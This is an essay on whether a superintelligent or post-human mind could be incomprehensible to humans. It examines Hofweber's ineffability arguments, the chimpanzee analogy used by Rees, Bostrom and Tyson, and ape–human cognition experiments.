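# Whether a Post-Human Intelligence Could Be Incomprehensible to Humans, and What Analogies Can Show About It

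## What does it mean to call a mind incomprehensible?

A post-human intelligence is a mind, biological or artificial, whose cognitive abilities greatly exceed those of any human. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such a mind could think in ways no human could follow, even with patient explanation. They often argue by analogy. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, compares our position to that of a chimpanzee faced with quantum theory. Their opponents answer that people can understand anything that has an explanation, given time and the right tools. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "incomprehensible" covers several different claims, ranging from some that are true even of a heap of sand to others that may not be true of anything.

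*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the first well-known definition of a superior machine. In it, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better ones, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on. This was an offhand precursor to the incomprehensibility claim, but being unable to guess a design in advance is very different from being unable to understand it once shown.

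The more common term today is superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains. He left open what such an intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a conversation.

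### What might be beyond us

One thing humans might be unable to comprehend is what a post-human mind knows. Suppose it has discovered something about physics that no human could understand. In that case, what we can't understand is a fact about the world, and the mind matters only because it discovered that fact.

A mind's conclusions can be clear even when the way it reaches them is opaque. People cannot say how they recognise a face, for example, but "that is my aunt" is easy to understand. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that some minds must be opaque to us in this way. His 2019 paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a human mind can be in only finitely many states and some possible minds can be in vastly more, so no human mind has room for a complete model of them. This is true, but it shows only that we could not store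 a complete model. By the same reasoning, a thunderstorm would be beyond human understanding, yet meteorologists understand thunderstorms fairly well without a complete model of one.

People may also understand a mind's aims but not its actions, or the reverse. Anyone can state the aim of a chess program, but its individual moves may baffle a grandmaster. For the reverse case, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a thought experiment from Arbital, an online reference site, in which people find a giant alien machine. They recognise metal pipes and superconducting cables and conclude that clever builders made it to move energy efficiently, but they never learn what the energy was for.

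A mind may also be incomprehensible in the sense that humans cannot know what it is like to be that mind. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) held that a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, and because most of them perceive the world by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks and detect the distance, size, shape and motion of objects from the echoes. A reader can try to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic. At best, that shows what it would be like for the reader to behave as a bat does, whereas Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

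Nagel's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, since he saw no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works. In a footnote, he also granted that imagination might give people a partial idea of the bat's experience, because some blind people detect nearby objects by the echo of a click or a cane tap. He argued that people must take up the bat's point of view even to form a conception of its experience, and that if they can do so only roughly, their conception will also be rough.

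If bats' experience is closed to us, the reason is that they are different from us, not that they are cleverer. Nagel adds that intelligent bats or Martians would find it just as hard to conceive of our experience. A superintelligence might be opaque in this way, but so might an unintelligent animal, and on Bostrom's definition a superintelligence might have no experience at all.

### Ways of failing to comprehend

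The most drastic way to fail to understand something is to be unable to represent it at all, whether in thought or in a sentence of any notation. Dogs are in this position with prime numbers. Some philosophers suspect that people have blind spots of the same kind, a condition Colin McGinn named cognitive closure.

A milder failure is to represent something correctly without grasping it intuitively, a distinction emphasized by the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that mathematicians can work out how many corners, edges and faces a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has, describe its symmetries and draw its projections in two or three dimensions. It is doubtful that any of them can visualize one the way everybody can visualize a cube. Similarly, the satellite positioning in a phone depends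 on physicists having described curved space-time correctly, but no physicist pictures it as easily as an apple falling from a tree.

Whether a theory represents the world correctly is independent of whether we can grasp it intuitively. A student of the history of astronomy can have a full intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, although the system is false. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles with extreme accuracy, yet the notion of a particle in two places at once still seems absurd. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, conclude that bewilderment is no evidence that the right theory is out of reach. That seems right, and it undermines many loose claims about superior minds. If the theories of a post-human intelligence would merely bewilder us, we would be in the same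 uncomfortable but familiar position as physics students.

People can also fail to follow an explanation. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred, along with the network's weights, would not help the applicant. Listing only the top one or two would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the others counted too. Yampolskiy therefore defines incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The words "completely" and "100%" make this a very strict standard. A doctor's account of why a patient has a fever would fail it, though hardly anyone would call fevers incomprehensible.

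Being unable to predict a mind is different from being unable to understand it. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know what move it would make at each turn. As Yampolskiy notes, they could predict only that it would try to win. Yet players can study its games afterwards, move by move. People can also predict things they do not understand. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone could explain why the sea rises. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge was making a claim about prediction when he wrote of an opaque wall across the future. It does not follow that the people who live behind the wall will find their world unintelligible.

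### Ineffable, unknowable, incomprehensible

Being "unable" to represent something could mean many things, and the philosopher Thomas Hofweber gives the most careful account. His *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* calls a fact ineffable if people can neither think it nor say it. He means thinking and saying with concepts, so a photograph of a strange object does not count as stating a fact about it. He also excludes the sense in which words fail to convey feelings. A person who says "I can't tell you how happy I am" can in fact tell you (very, very happy). The words don't give the listener a sense of how the happiness feels, but that is not a failure to describe it.

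Many facts are unknowable but easy to state. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even. Yet anyone can think that it was odd or that it was even, and one of those thoughts is true. Every ineffable fact is also unknowable, on the usual assumption that knowing something requires representing it.

Hofweber uses "incomprehensible" for what people cannot understand, which also doesn't imply that they cannot represent it. For example, it may be incomprehensible why there is anything at all, but a child can still say that there is something.

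Hofweber also uses sand to distinguish facts that are ineffable in practice from facts that are ineffable in principle. His example of the first kind is the exact distance, right now, between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. He puts the number of grains at about 10²⁴, which gives roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. Reciting one distance per second would take more than 10⁴⁰ years, and the universe is only a little over 10¹⁰ years old. No human will ever think or state the whole fact, but it consists entirely of simple parts like "these two grains are four metres apart", joined by "and". Hofweber calls such a fact "de facto ineffable". A fact is ineffable in principle, or "completely ineffable" in his terms, if a human mind could not represent it even with unlimited time and memory.

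Hofweber proposes an incommunicability test for whether a truth is beyond us in principle. The truth is beyond us if a creature that grasped it and had also mastered our language could not communicate it to us, no matter how hard it tried.

The test is useful because it sets aside limits that come only from our location. Hofweber holds the make-up of the human mind fixed and lets its location vary. Suppose, as some theories of reference have it, that nobody can think about a particular object without some causal connection to it. Then we cannot think any truth about a star too distant for its light to reach us. But an alien that knew the star could tell us its name for it, and we could then use that name, just as we talk about Socrates without having met him. Because the alien could communicate these truths to us, they are not incomprehensible by this test.

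Hofweber allows the alien to give us names for ordinary objects, such as stars, but not for facts or propositions. If the alien could name an entire truth "Bob", we could "say" anything just by announcing that Bob is true. Even with names for objects, the alien might be unable to tell us a truth whose structure requires a kind of sentence that human languages do not have and human minds cannot form. We can discuss such truths without contradiction, because saying that nobody can state a fact does not state that fact.

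### A proof with a trillion steps

Suppose a post-human mathematician gives us a proof of a theorem about whole numbers. The theorem fits on one line, but the proof has a trillion steps. A ten-year-old could check any single step, such as adding two numbers or concluding "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Someone who read one step every second, without stopping, would need about 32,000 years to finish.

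The theorem is not ineffable in any sense, since anyone can read it out. The proof as a whole is ineffable in practice but not in principle, for the same reason as the distances between the grains of sand. The mathematician could recite it to us, and the only obstacle is that we would die before the recitation ended.

The theorem can still be known to be true, because a computer can check that every step of its proof is valid. This verification establishes that the result is correct without showing anyone why it holds. Intuitive grasp fails differently here than it does with the tesseract, which has a short definition but which people can't picture. Each step of the proof is obvious, but together the steps give no intuitive grasp of the whole.

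As it stands, the proof is useless as an explanation. Yampolskiy counts explanations that are too long for anyone to survey as incomprehensible, and he remarks that a neural network rewritten as an enormous tree of "if" statements would be human-readable but not human-understandable. The proof is readable in the same way. But a long proof can have a short explanation. If the trillion steps turn out to be the same short argument applied to a billion cases, one paragraph will explain the proof to a mathematician. If they follow no pattern, there may be no way to explain it. Yampolskiy is pessimistic because he treats explaining as a form of lossless compression, and it is a theorem that some data cannot be compressed without loss. But good explanations often leave out information, and this makes them better.

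People could certainly predict that the last line would be the theorem and that the computer would accept each step, but nobody could say beforehand what step six hundred billion would be. The mathematician's aim is clear, but how it found the proof is not. A reader couldn't learn this from the trillion lines, because a proof sets out why a result follows, not how anyone found it. A reader would also learn nothing from them about what it is like to be the mathematician, if it is like anything.

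In another version of the story, the mathematician utters one short sentence in its own language. We ask for a translation, and after trying everything it reports that the thought cannot be expressed in any language a human could learn. We would be unable to understand this truth even in principle, though it takes only a second to express, whereas we could in principle understand the proof that takes 32,000 years. Living alongside a mind that was incomprehensible only because its thoughts were long would be very different from living alongside one whose thoughts we could not have, however short they were.

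### Where the disagreement lies

Hofweber calls it uncontroversial that some facts are ineffable in practice, and the sand on a beach is enough to show it. People also cannot foresee every move of a chess program that outplays them, and they use theories in physics that they cannot picture. We can reasonably expect a post-human intelligence to confront us with more of these limits, but that would be unsurprising, since we already meet them in things that are not superior minds.

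Stronger versions of these claims are disputed. Failures of intuitive grasp, for instance, may not be permanent. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the ideas of a moving Earth and lethal microbes once offended common sense as badly as quantum mechanics does now. On prediction, Yampolskiy himself reports that Bostrom disagrees and expects to be able to say a fair amount about what a superintelligence would do, even if not how it would do it.

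Daniel Dennett criticized Nagel's bat example, denying that the animal's consciousness is closed to us in any way that matters. He argued that anything theoretically important about it would be observable from outside, as the short range of the bat's sonar already is. Nagel had gone beyond the bat to suggest that there may be facts humans could never represent "even if the species lasted forever", because their minds cannot work with concepts of the required type.

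That last idea is the most contested, and it is what makes the comparison with chimpanzees compelling. Boudry and colleagues believe that those who accept permanent blind spots focus too much on the single unaided brain and too little on what people do with writing, mathematics, instruments and one another. Hofweber finds several strong arguments that some truths are ineffable in principle, but questions an assumption they all share. Neither side can settle the dispute with examples, because giving an example of a truth no human can state would mean stating it, and nobody can go through every truth to show that each can be stated. Believers therefore point to creatures whose blind spots people can see from outside.

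## How does the comparison with a chimpanzee work as an argument?

The argument usually starts with a chimpanzee, which cannot learn quantum mechanics, however patient the teacher, and does not know that the subject exists. Perhaps humans are in the same position with regard to something else. This idea is easy to grasp and hard to dismiss. Some writers use it only to encourage humility, while others use it to support claims about the minds that will come after ours. The comparison supports those claims much less well than it supports humility.

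### Who makes the comparison, and what for

Martin Rees has made the comparison for years, with different animals and subjects. HuffPost's *Will We Ever Figure It Out?* reports a Sci Foo talk at Google's headquarters in which he said that chimpanzees cannot appreciate the issues in quantum mechanics, let alone resolve them. In print he extends the point to humans. Rees (2010), in *In the beginning*, suggested that some aspects of reality might elude human brains as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), whose title states the belief he wants scientists to give up, he uses the example of non-human primates and Euclidean geometry. In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, republished by Confluence, he writes that physics may need concepts we are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism.

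These are claims about reality, and Rees hedges them. He calls the limit a "hunch", and in Prospect he asks readers only to stay open-minded about it. He also guessed in 2010 that our successors would find string theory easy but then run into mysteries of their own. *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015) instead makes a claim about machines, that electronic minds in space may develop insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse.

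Nick Bostrom uses the chimpanzee to argue for a conclusion about value. In *Transhumanist Values*, he observes that chimpanzees lack the mental equipment to understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated relationships. He suggests that we may similarly be unable to form a realistic intuitive idea of life as a radically enhanced human. He then uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. Since nobody can be fully acquainted with a way of living that their brain cannot support, some things may be valuable for us by our own standards even though we have no idea of them. This claim is weaker than Rees's because it concerns intuitive grasp, which people also lack for the tesseract, and does not require that any truth be impossible to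 state.

In *Cosmic Perspective*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson says that chimpanzees differ from us genetically only in "trifling ways", yet nobody will ever teach one long division. He asks readers to imagine a life-form whose brainpower exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's. Its toddlers would learn multivariable calculus, its schoolchildren would bring home theorems as good as our best to put on the refrigerator door, and its scholars would study Stephen Hawking because he was slightly cleverer than other humans. In a spoken version on the quotation site Quotewise, he says that bonobos share 98½ per cent of our DNA, and so asks listeners to imagine a species 1½ per cent beyond us in intelligence.

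The DNA figures don't support the argument, because a percentage of DNA doesn't measure intelligence. Tyson (2026) himself notes in *Take Me to Your Leader* that humans share 25 per cent of their genes with bananas and that an alien might have no genes at all. The toddlers are also less alien than they look, because human undergraduates pass exams in multivariable calculus and everything on the refrigerator door is the kind of thing humans produce. In the book, Tyson describes a species that finds our hardest subjects easy, which it could do without having any thoughts we couldn't follow.

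Hofweber's version of the comparison bears most directly on truths nobody could convey to us. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens or gods who look down on us as we look down on the bee, and could give examples of facts we cannot represent. His Oxford University Press blog post, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, uses a squirrel instead. A critic might object that bees have no concepts and so are a poor model for creatures that do, but Hofweber thinks this changes little. Whatever form the bee's information takes, it cannot represent the crisis, and the aliens could say something similar about our concepts.

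### The steps

Put together, and with the gaps filled in, these versions come to something like this:

1. Some facts are beyond chimpanzees in principle. No amount of time or teaching would enable a chimpanzee to represent the facts of quantum mechanics.
2. The reason lies in the make-up of chimpanzee minds, and not in where chimpanzees live or what they happen to have come across.
3. Human minds resemble chimpanzee minds in the respects that matter. They are finite, and they evolved to meet the needs of our ancestors.
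4. So some facts are probably beyond humans in principle too.
5. There could be a mind that stands to ours as ours stands to a chimpanzee's, and it would grasp some of those facts.
6. Some future mind, perhaps a machine, will be like that.
7. So part of what that mind thinks will be beyond us in principle.

The analogy takes us from step 3 to step 4. Steps 5 and 6 are further claims that need their own support. Hofweber's argument stops at step 4, since he says the facts would exist whether or not any aliens did. Rees usually stops there too and qualifies the claim with a "maybe", while Tyson begins at step 5.

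### What makes an analogy good

In an argument from analogy, we infer that two cases alike in known respects are also alike in a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the case we already know about the source and the case we want to learn about the target. Here chimpanzees are the source and humans are the target. John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The conclusion comes from what he called the neutral analogy, which consists of things that are true of the source but that nobody has yet established or ruled out for the target.

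| | Chimpanzees (source) | Humans (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Finite brains | Finite brains |
| Positive analogy | Brains that evolved to meet ancestral needs | The same |
| Negative analogy | No writing or mathematics | Both |
| Negative analogy | Cannot ask what they are missing | Can ask |
| Neutral analogy | Some facts are beyond them in principle | Unknown, and the point at issue |

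An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why an analogy can't be scored by counting the rows in such a table. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with", said of line segments. If swan A matches B and B matches C, for instance, then A matches C, and the same is true of the line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

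The philosopher of science Mary Hesse therefore looked at how the features within each column are related. In her view, a good analogy needs a causal relation, in the source, between the shared features and the one we want to infer. It also fails if the target is known to lack some essential property or cause in the source. Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, relaxed the requirement that the relation be causal, partly because mathematicians argue by analogy too. He asks for a "prior association", meaning a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. He also asks for "potential for generalization", meaning some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

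A case from pharmacology meets both requirements. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also dull pain, and it did. The guess was reasonable because the effects of both drugs depend on their chemistry.

In the chimpanzee argument, something must play the part of the chemistry and connect a finite, evolved brain with an inability to learn quantum mechanics. Hofweber has a candidate, although he presents it as a separate argument. Minds like ours developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, some of which we need to eat and others to avoid. There is no obvious reason why such a mind should be suited to the whole of reality.

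But physicists have finite, evolved brains too, and Rees himself marvels that brains formed on the savannah can make sense of atoms and the cosmos. Since humans can learn quantum mechanics and chimpanzees can't, having such a brain cannot be the whole reason chimpanzees fail. They must also lack something that humans have. That lack belongs in the negative analogy, the known differences between the two cases, so the argument fails by Hesse's standard because we know that the cause of the chimpanzee's limit is absent in us.

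A defender can instead argue more generally that every evolved mind may have a fixed repertoire, and that any fact requiring something outside it is out of reach. Humans would then have limits too, though different ones from chimpanzees. This is a better argument, and the bee, the squirrel and the mouse now strengthen it, because several analogies that support the same conclusion are stronger than one. But all these animals lack something humans have. If it is a general-purpose ability to represent things, as the physicist David Deutsch believes, then we can learn little about humans from even a thousand species without it. Someone who had seen only pocket calculators would be wrong to infer that a programmable computer can run only the functions printed on its buttons.

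I think most of the disagreement about step 4 should be about this point. It depends on what actually separates people from apes, and refining the analogy won't reveal that.

### A gap assumed in advance

In step 5, we imagine a mind that stands to ours as ours stands to a chimpanzee's. If "stands to" means that the mind is far quicker and remembers far more, we can grant the step, but nothing follows from it about truths we could never represent. If it means that the mind grasps truths we could never represent, the description already contains the conclusion, and a doubter has no new reason to accept it. This objection applies most strongly to Tyson's version because it starts from the imagined life-form.

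Being able to picture such a mind doesn't show that it is possible, either. We can picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although Euclid proved that there isn't one. Hofweber raises a similar doubt about his own argument. On a view he calls internalism, people who speak of "every fact" are generalizing over what can be said in their own language, not over facts that exist independently of them. It would follow that humans can represent every fact, that bees can't, and that no creature could represent more than we can, though aliens might still have better technology. Hofweber thinks that internalism is probably true, and that if it is, the argument from analogy is "in the end mistaken".

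Someone who rejects internalism, a contested view about language, can also answer the charge of circularity by leaving the aliens out. Hofweber points out in his Oxford University Press post that our brains are larger and more complex than a squirrel's, but much smaller than a truck. He argues that it would be lucky if brains of exactly our size were just good enough to represent everything, and that we shouldn't count on such luck.

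This argument is not circular, but it assumes that the ability to represent everything lies at the top of a long scale, and that we could have stopped anywhere on that scale. If there is instead a threshold past which a mind can represent anything, we could be past it without any fine tuning, and creatures able to debate the question may well be. Brain size alone is a poor guide to what a mind can represent. Whales have larger brains than we do but, as HuffPost notes, they lack our academic achievements.

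### Gaps seen only from above

In every confirmed case of a mind with a blind spot, a human has observed the blind spot in an animal. No mind has ever confirmed such a gap between itself and a more capable one. All the evidence therefore comes from animals that cannot discuss the question, but the argument applies it to humans, the only creatures that can.

The natural reply is that we should expect this, since nobody can point to a fact they are unable to represent. Hofweber sees that this doesn't explain why, if there are facts we can't represent, we never run into the limits of our concepts. We don't seem to open doors and see things that none of our concepts fit, so that we can only say "wow", and scientists don't seem to regularly trace problems to a point where their concepts fail.

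Hofweber explains this with an imaginary creature whose world consists of the whole numbers, positive and negative, and which can only add, subtract and multiply. From 7 and 8 it can get 15, −1 or 56, and any further step gives another whole number. It will never come across a half, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two of its numbers. The creature would find it obvious that whole numbers are all there is. His "sub-algebra hypothesis" is that the facts we can represent are closed in a similar way. When we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and when we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. If so, we would never come across the limit, because looking for causes and explanations would only lead us to other facts we can represent.

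This explains why we haven't found any limits to our understanding, but our failure to find them isn't evidence that they exist, since we would also find none if there were none. The hypothesis is also an extra assumption. Without it, we would expect a limited mind to notice its limits now and then, so our failure to find any counts slightly against there being limits.

Hofweber's picture also fits poorly with Rees's. Rees expects science to "hit the buffers", perhaps when physicists try to understand the bedrock of space and time, or when brain scientists try to understand brains. The sub-algebra hypothesis would leave ordinary research unaffected but would undermine sweeping claims about reality as a whole, such as the claim that everything is material. A stall in science would therefore be poor evidence for Hofweber's kind of limit, and it could have more ordinary causes, such as a lack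 of data.

### Asking what is missing

Unlike chimpanzees, humans wonder whether there is physics they will never learn, and they write down their unanswered questions for other people to work on. We could also question a superior mind if we met one. This difference is a serious part of the negative analogy because it clearly bears on whether we could understand such a mind.

Hofweber's distinction between two kinds of ignorance provides a reply. To know that mercury is toxic, a person must first be able to represent that it is toxic and then find out that this is true. In ordinary ignorance, like ours about the grains of sand in 1923, we fail at the second step. In "deep ignorance", we fail at the first and cannot even ask the question. Being able to ask "What are we missing?" doesn't cure deep ignorance, because this very general question gives us none of the specific questions we would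 need. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can suspect that they have a limit, but that suspicion doesn't enable them to overcome it.

Still, the ability to ask questions may help a lot in practice. Suppose a post-human intelligence builds an engine that no engineer can explain. The question "Why does it turn?" is about a particular event. If the sub-algebra hypothesis is true, we should generally be able to state the answers to such questions, even if we cannot tell that they are correct. An answer might be far too long for anyone to read, but it would then be ineffable only in practice.

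However, Hofweber proposed the hypothesis to explain why the world we live in never confronts us with the ineffable, and a mind that could grasp facts beyond us and act on them would change that world. We could represent its actions, but perhaps not all the thoughts that caused them. In the number example, this would be like presenting the whole-number creature with a half. The creature could learn to use the half by adding it to what it already had. Whether we could learn in the same way depends on whether our limits are fixed.

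### The size of the next gap

A large gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show that there is room for an equally large gap above us, or that anything is likely to cross it. Rees has compared us with chimpanzees and mice, and in 2010 he wrote that our distant successors will differ from us as much as we differ from an insect. These animals differ from us by very different amounts. If the comparison measured how far above us a future mind could be, changing the animal would change the result. In practice, the writer decides how far above us the future mind will be and then picks an animal to match.

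Rees also has a reason to expect a large gap that does not depend on the chimpanzee comparison. In his 2015 essay he argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and that no such limits apply to silicon, so further development could be as dramatic as the evolution from single-celled organisms to humans. This is a sensible argument for expecting powerful machines, but greater processing power does not establish step 7. A machine with more speed and memory can think thoughts that are too long for us, like the proof with a trillion steps. To be beyond us in principle, it would need a kind of representation that we lack, and extra hardware does not guarantee one.

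Tyson's point about genes suggests another reason. If a small biological change produced minds that could do physics, the next great step might also need only a small change. That would make a second gap easier to produce than most people would guess, but it would not show that there is a second gap to cross.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves serious investigation. One of its historical examples shows why the difference matters. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may be inhabited, because they orbit the Sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive, since Reid concluded only that the idea was "not unreasonable". John Stuart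 Mill was unimpressed, because we knew so little about the planets' other properties that might matter. Both reactions make sense, because Reid's argument made the question worth investigating but fell far short of showing that any of these planets was inhabited.

In much the same way, the chimpanzee supports the modest conclusion that nothing guarantees humans can understand everything. We hardly need the analogy for this, because Steps 1 and 2 already show that a mind can be clever, cope well with its surroundings and still be cut off from many facts without noticing. So we can't prove that we have no limits by pointing out that we don't notice any. Anyone who thinks human understanding is unlimited needs a positive argument that we differ from chimpanzees in the relevant way. Rees is entitled to the modest conclusion, and in most of his essays he claims little more.

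More differences between the two cases matter when the comparison is used to support the strong conclusion, that some particular future system will be beyond us. People would build a post-human machine, or at least the machine that built it, and could examine what they had made, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans and cannot examine a human brain to see how it works. HuffPost finds hope in this, suggesting that three-pound brains may be just good enough to build something that can understand the universe. Building a machine doesn't guarantee that we would understand it, but it does mean that the machine's relation to us would not be quite the same as our relation to any animal.

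Schaumann could check his analogy by giving meperidine to rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people. The closest equivalent for the chimpanzee comparison is to run the incommunicability test with a real system in place of Hofweber's alien. Even if the system always failed to communicate its point, we would still have to rule out that the explanation was merely too long.

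## What separates humans from chimpanzees, and could such a step happen again?

No chimpanzee has learned quantum theory, but the implications for humans depend on the reason. If chimpanzees lack an ability that humans have in full, we can't infer our own limits from their failure. But they may just have less of an ability that is also limited in humans, in which case a mind with more of it might understand things that we can't. Psychologists have run many experiments on how humans and chimpanzees differ and still disagree. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the subject "poorly understood".

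### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The simplest explanation is that humans have bigger brains, about three times the size of other great apes', and so are better at every kind of thinking. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea against the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another and that most of our other abilities come from using those skills.

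The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking food as its hiding place moved or raking in a reward with a stick. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both types of task.

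| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. The gap was widest in learning by watching, as the cultural hypothesis predicts.

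The tie is less impressive than it looks, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. Since the tests hardly distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, they may also fail to detect differences in physical reasoning between chimpanzees and children.

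Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children beat the apes on the physical tasks that required inferring a cause before acting, such as the noise task. So the human speciality may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would matter a good deal for the chimpanzee argument, because quantum theory is almost entirely about things nobody can see.

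### The chimpanzee who beat the students

One famous experiment seemed to show that chimpanzees surpass humans at a basic mental skill. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then flashed five numerals, covered them with white squares, and had the chimpanzees touch the squares in numerical order from memory. The shortest flash lasted 210 milliseconds, too little time for the eyes to search the screen.

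A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu did about equally well at every flash duration. Nine university students did worse as the flashes got shorter, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai, who scored below the students' average. The researchers concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

However, Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, reported that Ayumu was about 79 per cent accurate on the shortest flashes, and that two people matched him once they had practised. Cook (2010), working with Margaret Wilson, then trained two university students who substantially outperformed Ayumu. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Ayumu responded faster than human adults, in about 700 milliseconds against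 1,000 to 1,500, but those adults were also new to the task.

In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a blog post correcting his own earlier one, Collins cites a 2022 review that puts chimpanzee working memory at about two items, give or take one, well short of an adult human's. Estimates vary with the task, and Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports a task on which chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-old children. Neither finding supports the popular claim that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. If that claim were true, it would be hard to argue that humans are cleverer because they can hold more in mind.

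### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue for a sharp break between human minds and all others. They grant that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as one object being bigger than another, but claim that only humans can compare one relation with another when the two look nothing alike. Preschool children, for instance, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

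Some animals pass a test that seems to require this ability. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, or sees a mismatched pair and must choose another mismatch. Apes have passed it, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of shapes. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could succeed just by estimating how varied each display is and picking the one closest in variety to the first.

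An experiment with two baboons and two people supports their objection. Both species learned to match sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the sample from 16 icons to two. The people's performance didn't change significantly. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. An animal that judges by variety would make this mistake, since 16 different icons look very varied, but two different icons look hardly more varied than two identical ones.

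Penn and colleagues also think that only humans explain events by causes they cannot observe, such as beliefs or forces. A mind that could neither do this nor compare things that share no visible features would be very bad at physics. Students learn about an electron's wave partly by comparing it with ripples on a pond, though the two have no visible features in common.

Other psychologists accept much of this evidence but explain it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is central, but argue that relational ability and language strengthen each other as a child grows. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, suggests that the break may come from external symbol systems. If so, some of the apparent difference between human and chimpanzee brains comes from the symbol systems that humans have learned to use.

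### A scaled-up primate brain

If humans had an entirely new mental faculty, one might expect the human brain to be unusual. Cell counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suggest that it isn't, contrary to what neuroscientists long believed. Her team reduces brain tissue to a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts the nuclei. Herculano-Houzel reports in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the make-up of a scaled-up primate brain.

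Her counts also help explain why elephants and whales lack our cognitive abilities despite having larger brains. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times larger, while a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times larger. A large primate brain therefore holds many more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would, and Herculano-Houzel thinks a very large whale brain might even contain fewer neurons than a gorilla's.

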